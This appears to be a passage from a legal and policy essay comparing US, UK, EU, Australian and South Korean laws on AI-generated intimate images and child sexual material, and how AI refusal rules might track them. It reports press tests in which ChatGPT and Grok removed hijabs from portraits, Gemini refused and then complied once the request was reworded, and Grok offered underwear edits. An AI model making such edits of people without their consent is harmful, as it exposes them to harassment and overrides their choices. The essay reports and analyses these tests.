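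The Act excludes images that already count as child pornography or fall under section 1466A. Prosecutors have to bring those cases under the existing laws, which carry heavier sentences. A threat to publish a forgery of a minor can lead to 30 months in prison, or 18 months if the victim is an adult.

Consent does matter for minors in the platform-removal process, because people of every age must state that the image is not consensual. If a 16-year-old once told her boyfriend that he could post a picture, a platform that reads the Act literally might treat the picture as consensual, even though her agreement would be irrelevant to a criminal charge against him. A better reading is that a minor can't give the "voluntary authorization" the Act requires, but Congress did not say so.

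### Britain and the European Union

English law is broader. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and, since 1995, "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. "Indecent" is an easier standard to meet than obscenity or sexually explicit conduct, and juries judge it by ordinary standards of propriety. Making such an image is a crime even if it stays on the maker's computer, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the child exists.

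The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers images that do not look like photographs, such as drawings and obvious computer graphics. It makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image of a child", which is an image that is pornographic, has specified sexual content and is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The child can be imaginary. Anderegg would have had no equivalent of *Stanley* to protect him if he had kept the same images in England.

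The EU's child sexual abuse directive of 2011 requires member states to criminalise sexual material depicting children, including "realistic images". It gives states some discretion over realistic images that a person makes and keeps only for private use, provided that no real material was used to make them and there is no risk of dissemination. Member states can therefore come closer to the American position on private possession.

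That discretion matters less to a provider, because the AI Act's ban covers systems and their professional users. Under the Act's recitals, CSAM includes "wholly or partially synthetic material". The recitals limit the ban on intimate material to realistic depictions of identifiable people but set no such limits for CSAM. A system that reliably produced photorealistic sexual images of invented children could therefore breach the ban. It is less clear whether a cartoon generator could, because the recitals also describe the ban as aligned with the 2011 directive. Where national law gives them a defence, companies can test whether their systems refuse such requests. The recitals list red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, as an example of legitimate use.

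| Law | Synthetic material covered | Must the child be real? | Private possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: child pornography, identifiable minor | Images showing a recognisable minor in sexually explicit conduct | Yes | Crime |
| US: section 1466A | Obscene images, including drawings | No | Protected at home in *Anderegg* |
| England and Wales: pseudo-photographs | Indecent images that look like photographs | No | Crime |
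| England and Wales: prohibited images | Obscene pornographic drawings and other non-photographic images | No | Crime |
| EU: 2011 directive | Realistic images | No | States have some discretion |

### Actual age and apparent age

For a photograph or film of real sexual conduct, American law depends on a person's actual age, which can differ from how old they look. Traci Lords appeared in pornographic films before she turned 18, and those films were illegal regardless of how old she looked. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), which concerned a distributor of her films, the Supreme Court required proof that a defendant knew the performer was a minor. Federal law also requires producers of sexually explicit material to inspect each performer's identity document and record their date of birth.

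Apparent age matters more when an image is synthetic, because an invented person has no actual age. In American law, whether an image is "indistinguishable" depends on what an ordinary viewer would conclude. In England, a pseudo-photograph counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some physical features are those of an adult. The EU directive covers a person "appearing to be a child" but lets member states exempt cases where the person was in fact 18 or over.

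The age rule covers both actual and apparent age because an AI model needs both tests. If it went only by appearance, it would create a sexual image of a girl the user had described as 17 if she looked 25. If it went only by actual age, it would have no basis for refusing a realistic image of an unnamed person who looks 12. A model can still misjudge age from a photograph, as a later section discusses. A general refusal to depict anyone who looks young would also affect some adults, whose cases are harder.

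### Sixteen for sex, eighteen for images

In Britain and many American states, a 16-year-old can lawfully have sex but cannot lawfully pose for a sexual photograph. Congress raised the federal age for such images from 16 to 18 in 1984, and England made the same change through the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

Congress raised the age limit from 16 to 18 partly because it had found the lower limit hard to enforce. Teenagers reach puberty at different times, so prosecutors often could not prove that an unidentified person in a picture was under 16. With the limit at 18, a 14-year-old who looks 16 is still plainly covered. In *Bach*, the defendant had also photographed a 16-year-old and argued that the law could not punish him for recording someone with whom he could lawfully have sex. The Eighth Circuit rejected the argument, citing Congress's finding.

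The better moral argument is that an image lasts. A 16-year-old can end a relationship, but she can't take back an image that other people have copied, and adults can keep making money from it. This supports a higher age for images than for sex, but it doesn't show that the age should be 18 rather than 17. It also applies less strongly to a picture that a couple keeps to themselves.

Some laws make limited exceptions for images made with a young person's consent. In England, a partner who lives with a 16- or 17-year-old in an enduring family relationship can rely on the young person's consent to a photograph that shows the young person alone or with the partner. The EU directive lets member states exempt some private images made with the consent of young people who have reached the national age of sexual consent. These exceptions depend on facts about a relationship that a court can examine,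 and they give a company little reason to generate such images.

The age rule does not cover anyone who is, and looks, 18 or over. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of two classmates, aged 17 and 19, and asks for a synthetic nude of each. A model that applied only an age rule would refuse to depict the 17-year-old but could depict the 19-year-old without checking whether that student had consented.

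## Which depictions count: identifiable, realistic and intimate

Most laws on intimate images cover a depiction of an adult only if others can identify the person, it looks real and it shows something intimate. A person can therefore object strongly to a picture of themselves and still have no protection under these laws. Laws differ in how they define each of the three criteria. A provider can adopt the legal criteria in its refusal rule, or it can refuse more than the law requires.

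### Faces, birthmarks and names

The U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act protects an "identifiable individual", meaning someone who appears wholly or partly in the depiction and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" is shown with it. The Act gives a unique birthmark as an example, so a nude picture that stops at the neck can qualify if it shows a recognisable tattoo. Congress did not specify who must be able to recognise the person, so a scar that only their family knows about might be enough.

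The AI Act's ban uses the phrase "identifiable natural person" but does not define it. The GDPR defines people as identifiable if someone can single them out directly or indirectly, for example by a name, an online username or features of their body. Courts don't have to read the AI Act the same way, but lawyers will probably start with the GDPR definition, which is considerably wider than the American one.

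Suppose a user generates a picture of a nude woman seen from behind, with no distinctive features, and posts it with a colleague's full name as the caption. A name is not a face or a likeness. It could be a "distinguishing characteristic", but the birthmark example suggests that Congress meant bodily features. The U.S. Code's earlier *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* (2022), which gives victims the federal right to sue, supports that reading. Under that statute, a person can also be identifiable "from information displayed in connection with the visual depiction". Those words would cover a caption, but Congress left them out of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A captioned photograph of the colleague's real body, with no recognisable feature, could therefore meet the civil test for identifiability but not the criminal one.

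In the EU, the name would probably be enough to identify the colleague. It is less clear whether a picture of an invented body counts as a picture of her. The AI Act's recitals support counting it, because they treat a depiction as realistic even if it does not fully match the person's appearance.

When a user asks a model for an image of a real person, the name usually appears in the request rather than in a caption. If the user asks for a nude of a private person whose face the model has no data on, the image won't resemble that person, and it identifies nobody until the user attaches the name. A provider can still reasonably refuse, because the user has made clear whom they want to depict.

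### Lookalikes and composites

A user might ask for "a woman who looks exactly like" a named singer and insist that she is someone else. The disclaimer should make no difference under either law, because the image would still show the singer's likeness. But if a human lookalike poses for nude photographs, the pictures show the lookalike, so her consent is the one that matters, at least until somebody presents them as pictures of the singer.

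Voices raise the same problem. The essay *(Un)dressed* mentions an AI voice that OpenAI withdrew after users compared it to Scarlett Johansson's character in the film *Her*. OpenAI said a different actress had recorded it. With sexual audio, the person who recorded the voice might have agreed to its use, while listeners recognise someone else who has not.

Any realistic picture of an invented adult probably resembles a real person by accident. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes only people who knowingly publish a forgery, and someone who has never heard of the person the picture resembles has a good argument that they did not act knowingly. The EU recitals exclude accidental generation from the ban on use. A provider is also unlikely to breach the ban over a chance resemblance, since the ban concerns outcomes that users can reproduce.

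The most common composite puts one person's face on another person's body. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers the person whose face is used, who appears "in part". The 2022 civil statute is less clear, because it protects someone "whose body appears in whole or in part", and a defendant could argue that the body is someone else's. The person whose body is used may also have a complaint. For example, if an adult performer has a distinctive tattoo, viewers could identify both her and the woman whose face the user added, and neither has agreed to the combination.

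An image that blends several faces may leave nobody identifiable. This depends on the resulting image, not on how many photographs went into it. If friends of one of the women whose faces were used recognise her, she is identifiable even though the image is a blend.

### People who have died

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not mention the dead, and parts of it are hard to apply to them. Someone who has died cannot authorize publication, so on a literal reading every forgery of them lacks consent. Prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or was intended to. Actual harm must be to the depicted person, but the Act does not say whom the publisher must intend to harm. A man who posts a forged nude of a dead woman to torment her widower might therefore commit the offence. The widower would have more trouble using the removal process, because it requires a statement of the depicted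 person's own good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, and she could not have held a belief about an image made after her death.

The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, although member states can make their own rules for it. If courts give "natural person" the same meaning in the AI Act, the ban protects only living people.

A consent rule doesn't clearly settle how to treat the dead either. A provider could treat them as people who never consented, or decide that consent no longer matters once there is nobody to give it. Refusing seems better, because the user loses little, relatives may be badly hurt, and a model often can't tell whether a named person is still alive. A model should always refuse to sexualize a child who has died. The federal definition of an identifiable minor does not require the child to be living, and the age rule shouldn't either.

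### Realistic and "indistinguishable"

The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a demanding standard for a digital forgery: a reasonable person must be unable to tell it from an authentic image. An image with a sixth finger might not meet that standard, and neither might one with a large "AI-generated" stamp, since anyone who reads the stamp knows the image is fake. A court could ignore the stamp and look only at the body, but the Act's phrase "viewed as a whole" suggests that the stamp should count. Small flaws matter less under the federal definition covering minors, published on govinfo, which requires only that an image be "virtually indistinguishable" from the real thing.

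The EU test is whether a depiction is "realistic". Under the recitals, a depiction is realistic if the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, however absurd the setting. The recitals exclude "cartoonish or physically impossible" bodies. A photorealistic nude of an identifiable woman standing on the Moon is realistic in the EU because her body looks real, but it is probably not a digital forgery in the US because no reasonable person would think it authentic.

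The two tests seem to address different wrongs. The American test is mainly about deception, where viewers believe the person really posed for the picture. The EU test also covers a convincing view of someone's body that deceives nobody. The EU test is closer to what many victims complain about, since a classmate who knows a nude is fake can still pass it around. A provider that wants to follow one standard everywhere should therefore prefer the EU test.

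England's sharing offence, which covers convincing fakes, goes further than the revenge-porn offence it replaced, according to Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media*. The older offence excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them, and it still applies to conduct between 13 April 2015 and 30 January 2024. Australia's Online Safety Act also covers images that only appear to show a person, and The Spectator Australia reports that an Australian court has held that sexual deepfakes meet the Act's definition of an intimate image.

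### Drawings, audio and text

Most of these laws are about pictures that look like photographs. An explicit cartoon of a colleague, a clip in her cloned voice and a sexual story that names her can all humiliate her, but few of the laws cover them.

| Law | Drawings | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act, forgery offence | Only if indistinguishable from an authentic image | No | No |
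| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform removal | Possibly | No | No |
| US: section 1466A, minors only | Yes | No | No |
| England and Wales: making and sharing offences | Only if they look like a photograph or film | No | No |
| EU: AI Act ban on intimate material | Only if realistic | Yes | Not named |
| Australia: Online Safety Act | Unclear | No | No |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal process may cover more depictions than its criminal provisions do. Platforms must remove an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person who did not consent to its publication, and the removal provisions do not require the depiction to be a digital forgery. As worded, they could cover an explicit cartoon of a recognisable woman. Congress may not have intended this, but platforms have 48 hours to respond and little reason to dispute the point.

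Only the EU ban explicitly mentions audio. It covers realistic audio of an identifiable person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", which clearly includes a fake recording of someone having sex. A court would have to decide whether it also covers a cloned voice reading an erotic story, since the person in that recording does nothing sexual except speak.

The ban also covers "similar material", but text doesn't fit that term well, because the recitals explain realism in terms of a face, a voice or a body, and a written story contains none of these. The image laws therefore settle almost no questions about what a text-only chatbot may write about adults. An explicit story about a named colleague may fall under harassment law once the user sends it to her, and under defamation law if readers take it as fact, but writing it for oneself is usually lawful. A provider that refuses such requests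 is applying the moral argument for consent to text, which legislators have mostly left alone.

The age rule has to cover every medium, so a provider can't rely on the image statutes to define what its model must refuse about minors. The EU's 2011 directive defines child pornography mainly as material that "visually depicts" a child, so the AI Act's ban on systems that generate CSAM does not clearly cover text or audio. Sexual audio in a real child's cloned voice may instead fall under the ban on intimate material, which protects identifiable people of any age. Text about adults may deserve more leniency than images, because readers rarely mistake a story for a record of real events and fiction about real people has a long history, but neither reason justifies leniency when the story is about a real child.

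### Body parts and underwear

The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses the definition of intimacy in the 2022 civil statute. The U.S. Code lists the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus and "post-pubescent female nipple". According to Chandra Law's *Federal civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, the definition also covers the transfer of sexual fluids and an identifiable person engaging in sexual conduct. The EU recitals have a similar list but add exposed buttocks and the rest of the female breast. They introduce the list with "notably", so it may not be complete. Minnesota's nudification law has a wider list, which matters to the free-speech dispute discussed later.

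The American definition counts the listed body parts only when they are "uncovered". Publishing a realistic picture of a colleague in lingerie is therefore not an offence under the Act unless the picture also shows sexual conduct. When Reuters tested whether Grok would sexualise photographs, its reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, which Reuters said could fall under the Act.

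English law is broader. Under the Sexual Offences Act, a person is in an intimate state if the picture shows their exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, and "exposed" includes parts covered only by underwear or visible through wet or transparent clothing. The definition also covers sexual acts and using the toilet. It excludes things ordinarily seen on a public street, but this exclusion doesn't apply to breastfeeding. A bikini covers about as much as underwear and is common on beaches but not on most high streets, so prosecutors could argue that a picture of someone wearing one is covered, though they might not succeed.

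The EU recitals allow for clothed and partly clothed images, including those made by "try-on applications", which let shoppers see themselves in clothes they might buy. A lingerie shop can offer such an app without breaching the ban if the pictures expose no intimate parts. But a man in England who uploads a colleague's photograph to the same app may commit the offence of creating an intimate image without consent.

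Australia has the broadest definition of an intimate image. eSafety's *IBA Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025), which explains the regulator's powers over image-based abuse, lists the genital or anal area "whether bare or covered by underwear", the breasts of anyone who identifies as female, transgender or intersex, and private activities such as showering. It also includes a person "without attire of religious or cultural significance" that they would normally wear in public, so a picture of a woman's hair can be an intimate image. In every case, the picture must also show the person in circumstances where an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy.

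The table applies these definitions to four edits of an ordinary photograph of an adult woman.

| Result of the edit | United States: TAKE IT DOWN Act | European Union: AI Act | England and Wales | Australia: Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | Intimate | Intimate | Intimate | Intimate if the circumstances are private |
| Underwear | Not intimate | Not intimate | Intimate | Intimate if the circumstances are private |
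| Bikini | Not intimate | Not intimate | Arguable | Arguable |
| Hijab removed, otherwise clothed | Not intimate | Not intimate | Not intimate | Intimate if the circumstances are private |

### The Guardian's head-covering test

Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photograph of a real Muslim woman on X in 2026. The original showed her crossing a street in a hijab and a full-length dress. In Odoul's version, her hair and arms were bare. The Guardian then tested whether four chatbots would make similar edits, and published the results on 1 October. The newspaper could not establish whether Odoul had made the edit himself or which software was used, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026).

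Young (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* that both chatbots removed a hijab when asked. Google's Gemini at first refused, on the ground that it could not alter someone's appearance without their consent. When the Guardian asked it to make the woman look more "western", it produced a picture of her without the hijab. Anthropic's Claude cannot edit images, but it answered that it would not remove a real woman's hijab even if it could, because the edit concerns her religious identity and someone could use it to harass or misrepresent her.

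ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. Gemini removed the habit but again refused to remove the turban until asked for a more western look.

ChatGPT and Grok both refused to edit out a woman's dress. ChatGPT said that removing the hijab only "changes a head covering", whereas removing the dress would expose the woman's body. When pressed, it conceded that exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab "can be a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice". Grok said it had treated the hijab as a simple change of clothing or hair. It also offered to replace the dress with underwear or a "partial reveal". Editing an image of a real woman to show her in underwear without her consent could be a crime in England.

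These results should be interpreted with some caution. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) notes that the Guardian used AI-generated portraits, so there was no real woman to ask for consent. The chatbots might have refused more often with a photograph of a real person. Their explanations are also weak evidence of why they complied or refused, since a model can give a plausible reason for its behaviour that did not influence it.

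Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* reports a similar result from a test of different products on real photographs. Its author uploaded pictures of women wearing hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two removed the hijab entirely and replaced it with invented hair. The other three were inconsistent, sometimes keeping a distorted hijab. The author thinks this points to a problem in the services' design. If the services removed the hijabs without being asked, a rule about refusing requests would not have helped.

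### Exposed skin and consent

ChatGPT's distinction between the hijab and the dress is close to the one in American and EU law. Both depend on how much of the body an image exposes. This test is fairly easy to apply, because a classifier can detect nudity without knowing anything about the person. It protects people against sexual exposure but doesn't account for what they themselves consider private.

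A consent test protects people's control over how others depict them. Removing a woman's hijab from a photo without her consent overrides her choice to cover her hair in public, even though the edited image shows no more skin than most office portraits. If another woman asks for a nude of herself, the image overrides nobody's choice. A test based on exposed skin gets both cases wrong if the aim is to protect consent. Consent can also matter when an edit adds clothing. *(Un)dressed* describes AI systems covering up women who had chosen revealing outfits, and no intimate-image law treats this as a wrong.

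A consent test needs some limit, because few people would want a model to require proof of consent before it brightens a group photograph or changes the colour of someone's jacket. The intimacy threshold determines which edits are serious enough to need the person's agreement, and the argument is about where to set it. Eviane Leidig, a researcher at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, told the Guardian that unveiling Muslim women may not clearly violate platform rules "but it's still harmful".

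Under Australia's approach, whether an image is intimate can depend on the person depicted. A bare head may be intimate for a woman who wears a hijab every day but not for an actress who wore one for a single role. A model can't reliably tell the two apart from one photograph. It could refuse to remove any religious head covering from a real person without their consent. This would sometimes block a legitimate request from a costume designer, but it wouldn't require guessing anyone's faith.

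Even the Australian definition might not cover Odoul's picture, because it shows the woman in a street, where people do not normally expect privacy. She could argue that she uncovers her hair only in private, so a picture showing her hair belongs to her private life whatever background the editor chose. The same argument would help the victim of a fake nude set in a public place, and a court that rejected it would leave a large gap in the law on deepfakes.

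An American court may soon have to consider an AI-generated image that removes a woman's hijab. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X Corp. on 18 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She alleges that Grok posted images of her in bikinis and lingerie, including one with her hijab and original outfit removed. The allegations are unproven. In her complaint, she argues that the removal of the hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization" but targeted her religious identity. Her first claim relies on a California statute about sexually explicit material, which will be difficult to apply to an image whose main harm is showing her without her hijab. Her claims for negligence and emotional distress don't depend on which body parts an image shows.

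She also wants the court to order the companies to refuse any prompt that asks to remove clothing from an identifiable real person. That rule would cover the removal of her hijab without requiring a judge to decide whether hair is intimate. Read literally, it would also prevent a user from editing out a man's winter coat in a holiday photograph.

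## Intent and harm

To convict someone under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of publishing a forged nude of an adult without consent, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or that publication did cause it. In England and Wales, making such a picture without consent is an offence whatever the maker's reasons, even if no harm follows. South Korea has also dropped its motive requirement for makers.

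### Harm and purpose in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

When the person depicted is an adult, the U.S. Act requires proof that the publisher either intended harm or caused it, and the harm caused can be psychological, financial or reputational. A man who posts a forged nude of a colleague as a joke can be guilty if it leaves her needing treatment for anxiety. If he posts it to get her fired, he can be guilty even if she keeps her job. The Act doesn't cover a publisher who meant no harm if prosecutors can't prove that the victim suffered any.

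When the person depicted is a minor, the prosecution must always prove an abusive or sexual intention, and proof of actual harm can't replace it. Someone who posts a forged nude of a 16-year-old only to show off new software could therefore argue that they had no such intention, even if the post devastates her. That argument would fail if she were 20, because actual harm could then substitute for intent. Even with a minor, it probably won't succeed often, since humiliation is such an obvious result that a jury can infer the poster intended it.

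Ireland uses an intermediate test. According to Bailie, distributing an intimate image without consent is an offence there if the person intends harm or is reckless about causing it. Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a risk, so the offence covers a person who shared the picture as a joke but realised it might hurt someone.

| Law | Act | Motive or harm that prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
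| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act, adults | Publishing | Intent to cause harm, or actual harm |
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act, minors | Publishing | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade, or to arouse or gratify |
| Ireland | Distributing | Intent to cause harm, or recklessness |
| England and Wales: 2015 offence, since replaced | Disclosing | Intent to cause distress |
| England and Wales: section 66B | Sharing | None for the basic offence |
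| England and Wales: creation offence | Making | None |
| South Korea, as amended in 2024 | Making | None; previously, intent to distribute |

### Why England gave up the motive test

England's 2015 revenge-porn offence required an intention to distress the person depicted. Showing that distress was a natural and probable consequence was not enough. A man who shared his former girlfriend's pictures in a group chat to impress his friends could admit he knew it would upset her and still have a defence.

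The Law Commission advises the government on law reform in England and Wales. Its *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) found that the existing intimate-image offences covered only two motives, sexual gratification and causing distress or humiliation. People also took and shared images for money, for status, in exchange for other images, as a joke or for no clear reason. Even when a defendant had one of the two covered motives, prosecutors often struggled to prove it. Many victims told the Commission that their cases were not prosecuted for this reason, according to its *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims*. The Revenge Porn Helpline said the motive requirement had left "thousands of people unsupported and unvalidated", as The Independent reported in *Government told to criminalise ‘downblousing’ and sharing pornographic deepfakes*.

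The Commission recommended a basic offence with no motive element and a maximum sentence of six months. Anyone who acted to humiliate the victim or for sexual gratification would face a more serious charge, with a maximum of two or three years. The Commission thought these motives made the offender more blameworthy, but it did not think they made the harm worse. Parliament adopted much the same structure for the sharing offence.

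When the government first drafted an offence of making synthetic images, it again made the offence depend on motive. The clause in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* covered people who intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. It would not have covered a man who made a nude image of a colleague for another reason, such as to win a bet.

Members of the House of Lords had already objected to this approach. In a December 2024 debate, republished by the website Parallel Parliament, one peer said that a law requiring proof of intent was "worse than useless". The government gave way the next month, when the justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, promised an offence with "no additional intent element", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025). Lord Pannick, a barrister, welcomed the change because defendants would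 otherwise offer "all sorts of spurious explanations".

Baroness Owen, who led the campaign for the offence, read out some requests that men had posted alongside ordinary photographs of women. One man said he chose his target because she was "hot" and had "a huge ego and this will humble her" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). The remark about her ego would have been good evidence of an intention to humiliate. If he had said only that she was "hot", prosecutors would have had to prove that he sought sexual gratification, and he could have claimed that he simply admired her looks. Under a consent test, they would not have to prove either motive.

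### Harm before anyone sees the image

Some people in the English discussions suggested that there was no crime until someone saw, shared or knew about the image. Lord Browne answered by citing a briefing in which Clare McGlynn wrote that victims experience the making of a deepfake as a sexual assault and its existence as a threat. This is a good answer for women who find out, but it does not resolve the private-fantasy objection, which concerns images the woman may never learn about.

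Fear can also spread to people who don't know whether anyone has made an image of them. 백 and 박 (2025) include this fear in what they call "anxiety harm" in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report for a provincial foundation in South Korea. They cite an education ministry survey of teenagers after a wave of deepfake cases in schools. In the survey, 85.9% of girls and 63.1% of boys said the cases had made them anxious, and a court could not attribute that anxiety to any one picture.

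A harm requirement can also open the victim's suffering to dispute at trial. She may have to describe her treatment or lost work, and a defence lawyer can suggest that she coped well. McGlynn and Rackley (2021), in *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse*, supported an offence that would not require proof of specific harms.

### Motive and knowledge in South Korea

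Before the 2024 amendment, South Korean law punished making a sexual deepfake, with up to five years in prison, only if the maker intended to distribute it (CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos*, 2024). Lawmakers dropped that requirement after public outrage over images shared in Telegram chat rooms. Police had arrested 387 people for sexual deepfake crimes that year, 80% of them teenagers. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said the authorities should "never" overlook such crimes committed "in the name of curiosity" (Daum's *Legal revisions approved to punish purchase, possession or download of deepfake porn*). A teenager who makes a deepfake out of curiosity may well not intend to distribute it, in which case the old law would not have punished him for making it.

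A committee had added the word "knowingly" to the offence of possessing or viewing such material, but the National Assembly removed it just before passing the bill by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* concludes that people can now be punished even if they did not know that a video was a deepfake. That may overstate the effect, because South Korea's criminal code generally requires knowledge of the facts that make an act a crime. Perhaps for this reason, some lawmakers had objected that the word conflicted with existing legal terminology.

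Dropping a knowledge requirement is much riskier than dropping a motive requirement. A man who makes a nude image of his classmate knows what he is doing, whatever his motive, but someone who opens a mislabelled file may not know what it contains.

### What an intent element protects

Supporters of an intent element want to spare people who are careless and people who disclose an image for a good reason. The Law Commission's basic offence requires no particular motive, but it still spares most careless people because it covers only intentional taking or sharing of an intimate image. Someone who sends the wrong file by accident, or photographs a beach without noticing a nude sunbather in the background, commits no offence.

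People who share intimate images for a good reason are harder to protect from liability, as the Illinois case *People v. Austin* (2019) shows. Bethany Austin had found a neighbour's nude pictures among her fiancé's messages. After the engagement ended, he blamed her, so she sent relatives her own account with the pictures. She argued that the state's law was unconstitutional partly because it did not require malice. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that the sender's motive has no inherent connection with the invasion of the victim's privacy. That seems right about the neighbour, who lost as much privacy as she would have if a blackmailer had sent the pictures. Austin was still less blameworthy than a blackmailer, which is a reason to consider motive at sentencing.

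English law protects people who disclose images for legitimate reasons through a defence of reasonable excuse. The drawback is that the defendant has to prove the excuse, whereas the prosecution would have to prove a bad motive if the offence required intent. Parliament included the same defence in the offences of making and requesting synthetic images. Lord Pannick could not think of a reasonable excuse for making one without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, and Baroness Owen tried to have the defence removed. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* kept the defence but requires the government to publish a review of how it works by early February 2028.

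The case against a motive requirement is stronger for making images than for sharing them. People sometimes need to show others an authentic image without permission, because it may be evidence of an assault or a medical condition. Almost nobody needs to fabricate a nude of someone without their consent, since the image isn't evidence of anything the person did.

### Stated purposes and stated malice

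Courts can infer a defendant's purpose from messages, search history and what the defendant did with the image. A model usually has only the user's explanation, which is easy to make up. If models make pictures for users who say "it's for a medical textbook", people will soon learn to say it. Lord Pannick was worried about the excuses of defendants, who face cross-examination, whereas a user whose explanation fails can start a new conversation and try another.

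Openly stated malice is much better evidence of intent than an innocent explanation, because people rarely invent a motive that makes them look bad. Suppose that 10% of the people who request a certain edit mean harm. If 80% of them and 90% of everyone else would offer an innocent explanation, hearing one lowers the probability of malice only from 10% to 9%. Now suppose that 5% of the malicious users, but only 0.1% of the others, would say that they want to humiliate the person. Hearing that raises the probability from 10% to about 85%. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry should hold for any plausible ones.

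Under a consent rule, a model should refuse to make a nude of an unconsenting colleague even if the user speaks kindly of her. Malice matters more when the model might otherwise comply. If a user says a colleague has agreed to a swimsuit picture and adds that it will "teach her a lesson", that remark is a good reason to doubt that she agreed. The model should still take it into account if the user then calls the request an art project. Malice also matters for requests that look harmless in isolation, such as writing a caption for an image the user made elsewhere.

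Angry language is not always evidence of a harmful request. A woman whose former partner has posted fakes of her may write that she wants to destroy him and then ask for help with a police statement. The model should help her, because an accurate statement to the police is legitimate even if she is furious.

A model can't determine whether a particular image will cause harm, but a provider can estimate what would happen if the model complied with every similar request. Even if most users kept the images private, the few who posted them could do serious damage, and the provider should account for that damage when writing the rule.

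The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it an offence to threaten to publish an intimate image in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The Law Commission recommended that the English threat offence should apply even if the image does not exist, and Parliament agreed. A text-only assistant can therefore help someone commit this crime. It should refuse to write a message threatening to post a woman's nudes, even if the user says that she owes him money and he is bluffing.

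### Medical, legal and reporting exceptions

The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts several kinds of disclosure made reasonably and in good faith, as well as disclosures reasonably intended to help the person depicted. The Law Commission has a similar list of reasonable excuses, which covers criminal investigations, legal proceedings and genuine medical, scientific or educational purposes, and adds the public interest. These exceptions mostly concern showing an existing image to someone who needs to see it. A text assistant can support that work without producing a sexualized depiction.

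| Exception in the Act | Help a text assistant should give | Request the exception does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the police or reporting unlawful content | Drafting a statement or a complaint to a school | Recreating an image that the user has lost |
| Legal proceedings | Organising a timeline of messages and posts | Generating a nude as an exhibit |
| Medical, scientific or educational purposes | Explaining how clinicians document an injury | Making a nude of a named patient who has not agreed |
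| Seeking help after receiving an unsolicited image | Writing to a helpline or an employer | Making a similar image of the sender |
| Helping the person depicted | Drafting a removal request | Making a fake to show her what is possible |

Some of these tasks require a factual description of what an image shows. A victim may need to tell the police that a forgery shows her naked, and a model that refused to write "naked" could not help her do that. The description should be no more detailed than the report requires. The same applies when the victim is 15. The age rule prohibits sexualizing her, but it is no reason to refuse to help her report what someone else did.

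The Act also exempts a person who publishes an image of "himself or herself". Read literally, this exemption could protect a man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner, even if she never agreed to the posting. A court might reject that reading, and a provider should, because a user who appears in a picture can consent only for himself.

### Drafting a removal request

Helping with a removal request is probably the most useful thing a text assistant can do under these exceptions. The request must include a signed statement that the image is not consensual, contact details, and enough information for the platform to find the image.

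A model can draft all of this without seeing the image. A link is usually enough to locate it, and the statement can be as short as "I am the person shown, and I did not agree to this being posted." If the image is a forgery, the victim can also point to the ordinary photograph that someone altered. Children can use a free NCMEC service, also called Take It Down, which creates a digital fingerprint of the picture on the child's device so participating platforms can look for copies.

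The Congressional Research Service notes some doubt about whether the removal duty covers forgeries, because Congress used the term "digital forgery" in the criminal provisions but not in the removal provisions. However, the Act defines a forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the term the removal provisions use. A victim of a synthetic image therefore has a good argument for removal, and the model should help her make it.

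A dishonest user could ask for the same help to remove a lawful picture. That risk is worth accepting in most cases, because a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but a victim can't retrieve the copies strangers made while hers was online. But if a user admits that the woman in the picture consented to its publication and that he only wants it removed because it embarrasses him, the model should not write a statement that she didn't consent.

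## Public figures, satire and free speech

Famous people have the same protection as anyone else under most of these laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the English offences and the EU's ban have no exception for politicians or celebrities as such. However, two conditions in the American Act can have a similar effect. When the depicted person is an adult, prosecutors must prove that what the image depicts is "not a matter of public concern" and that the person did not voluntarily expose it "in a public or commercial setting".

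### Matters of public concern

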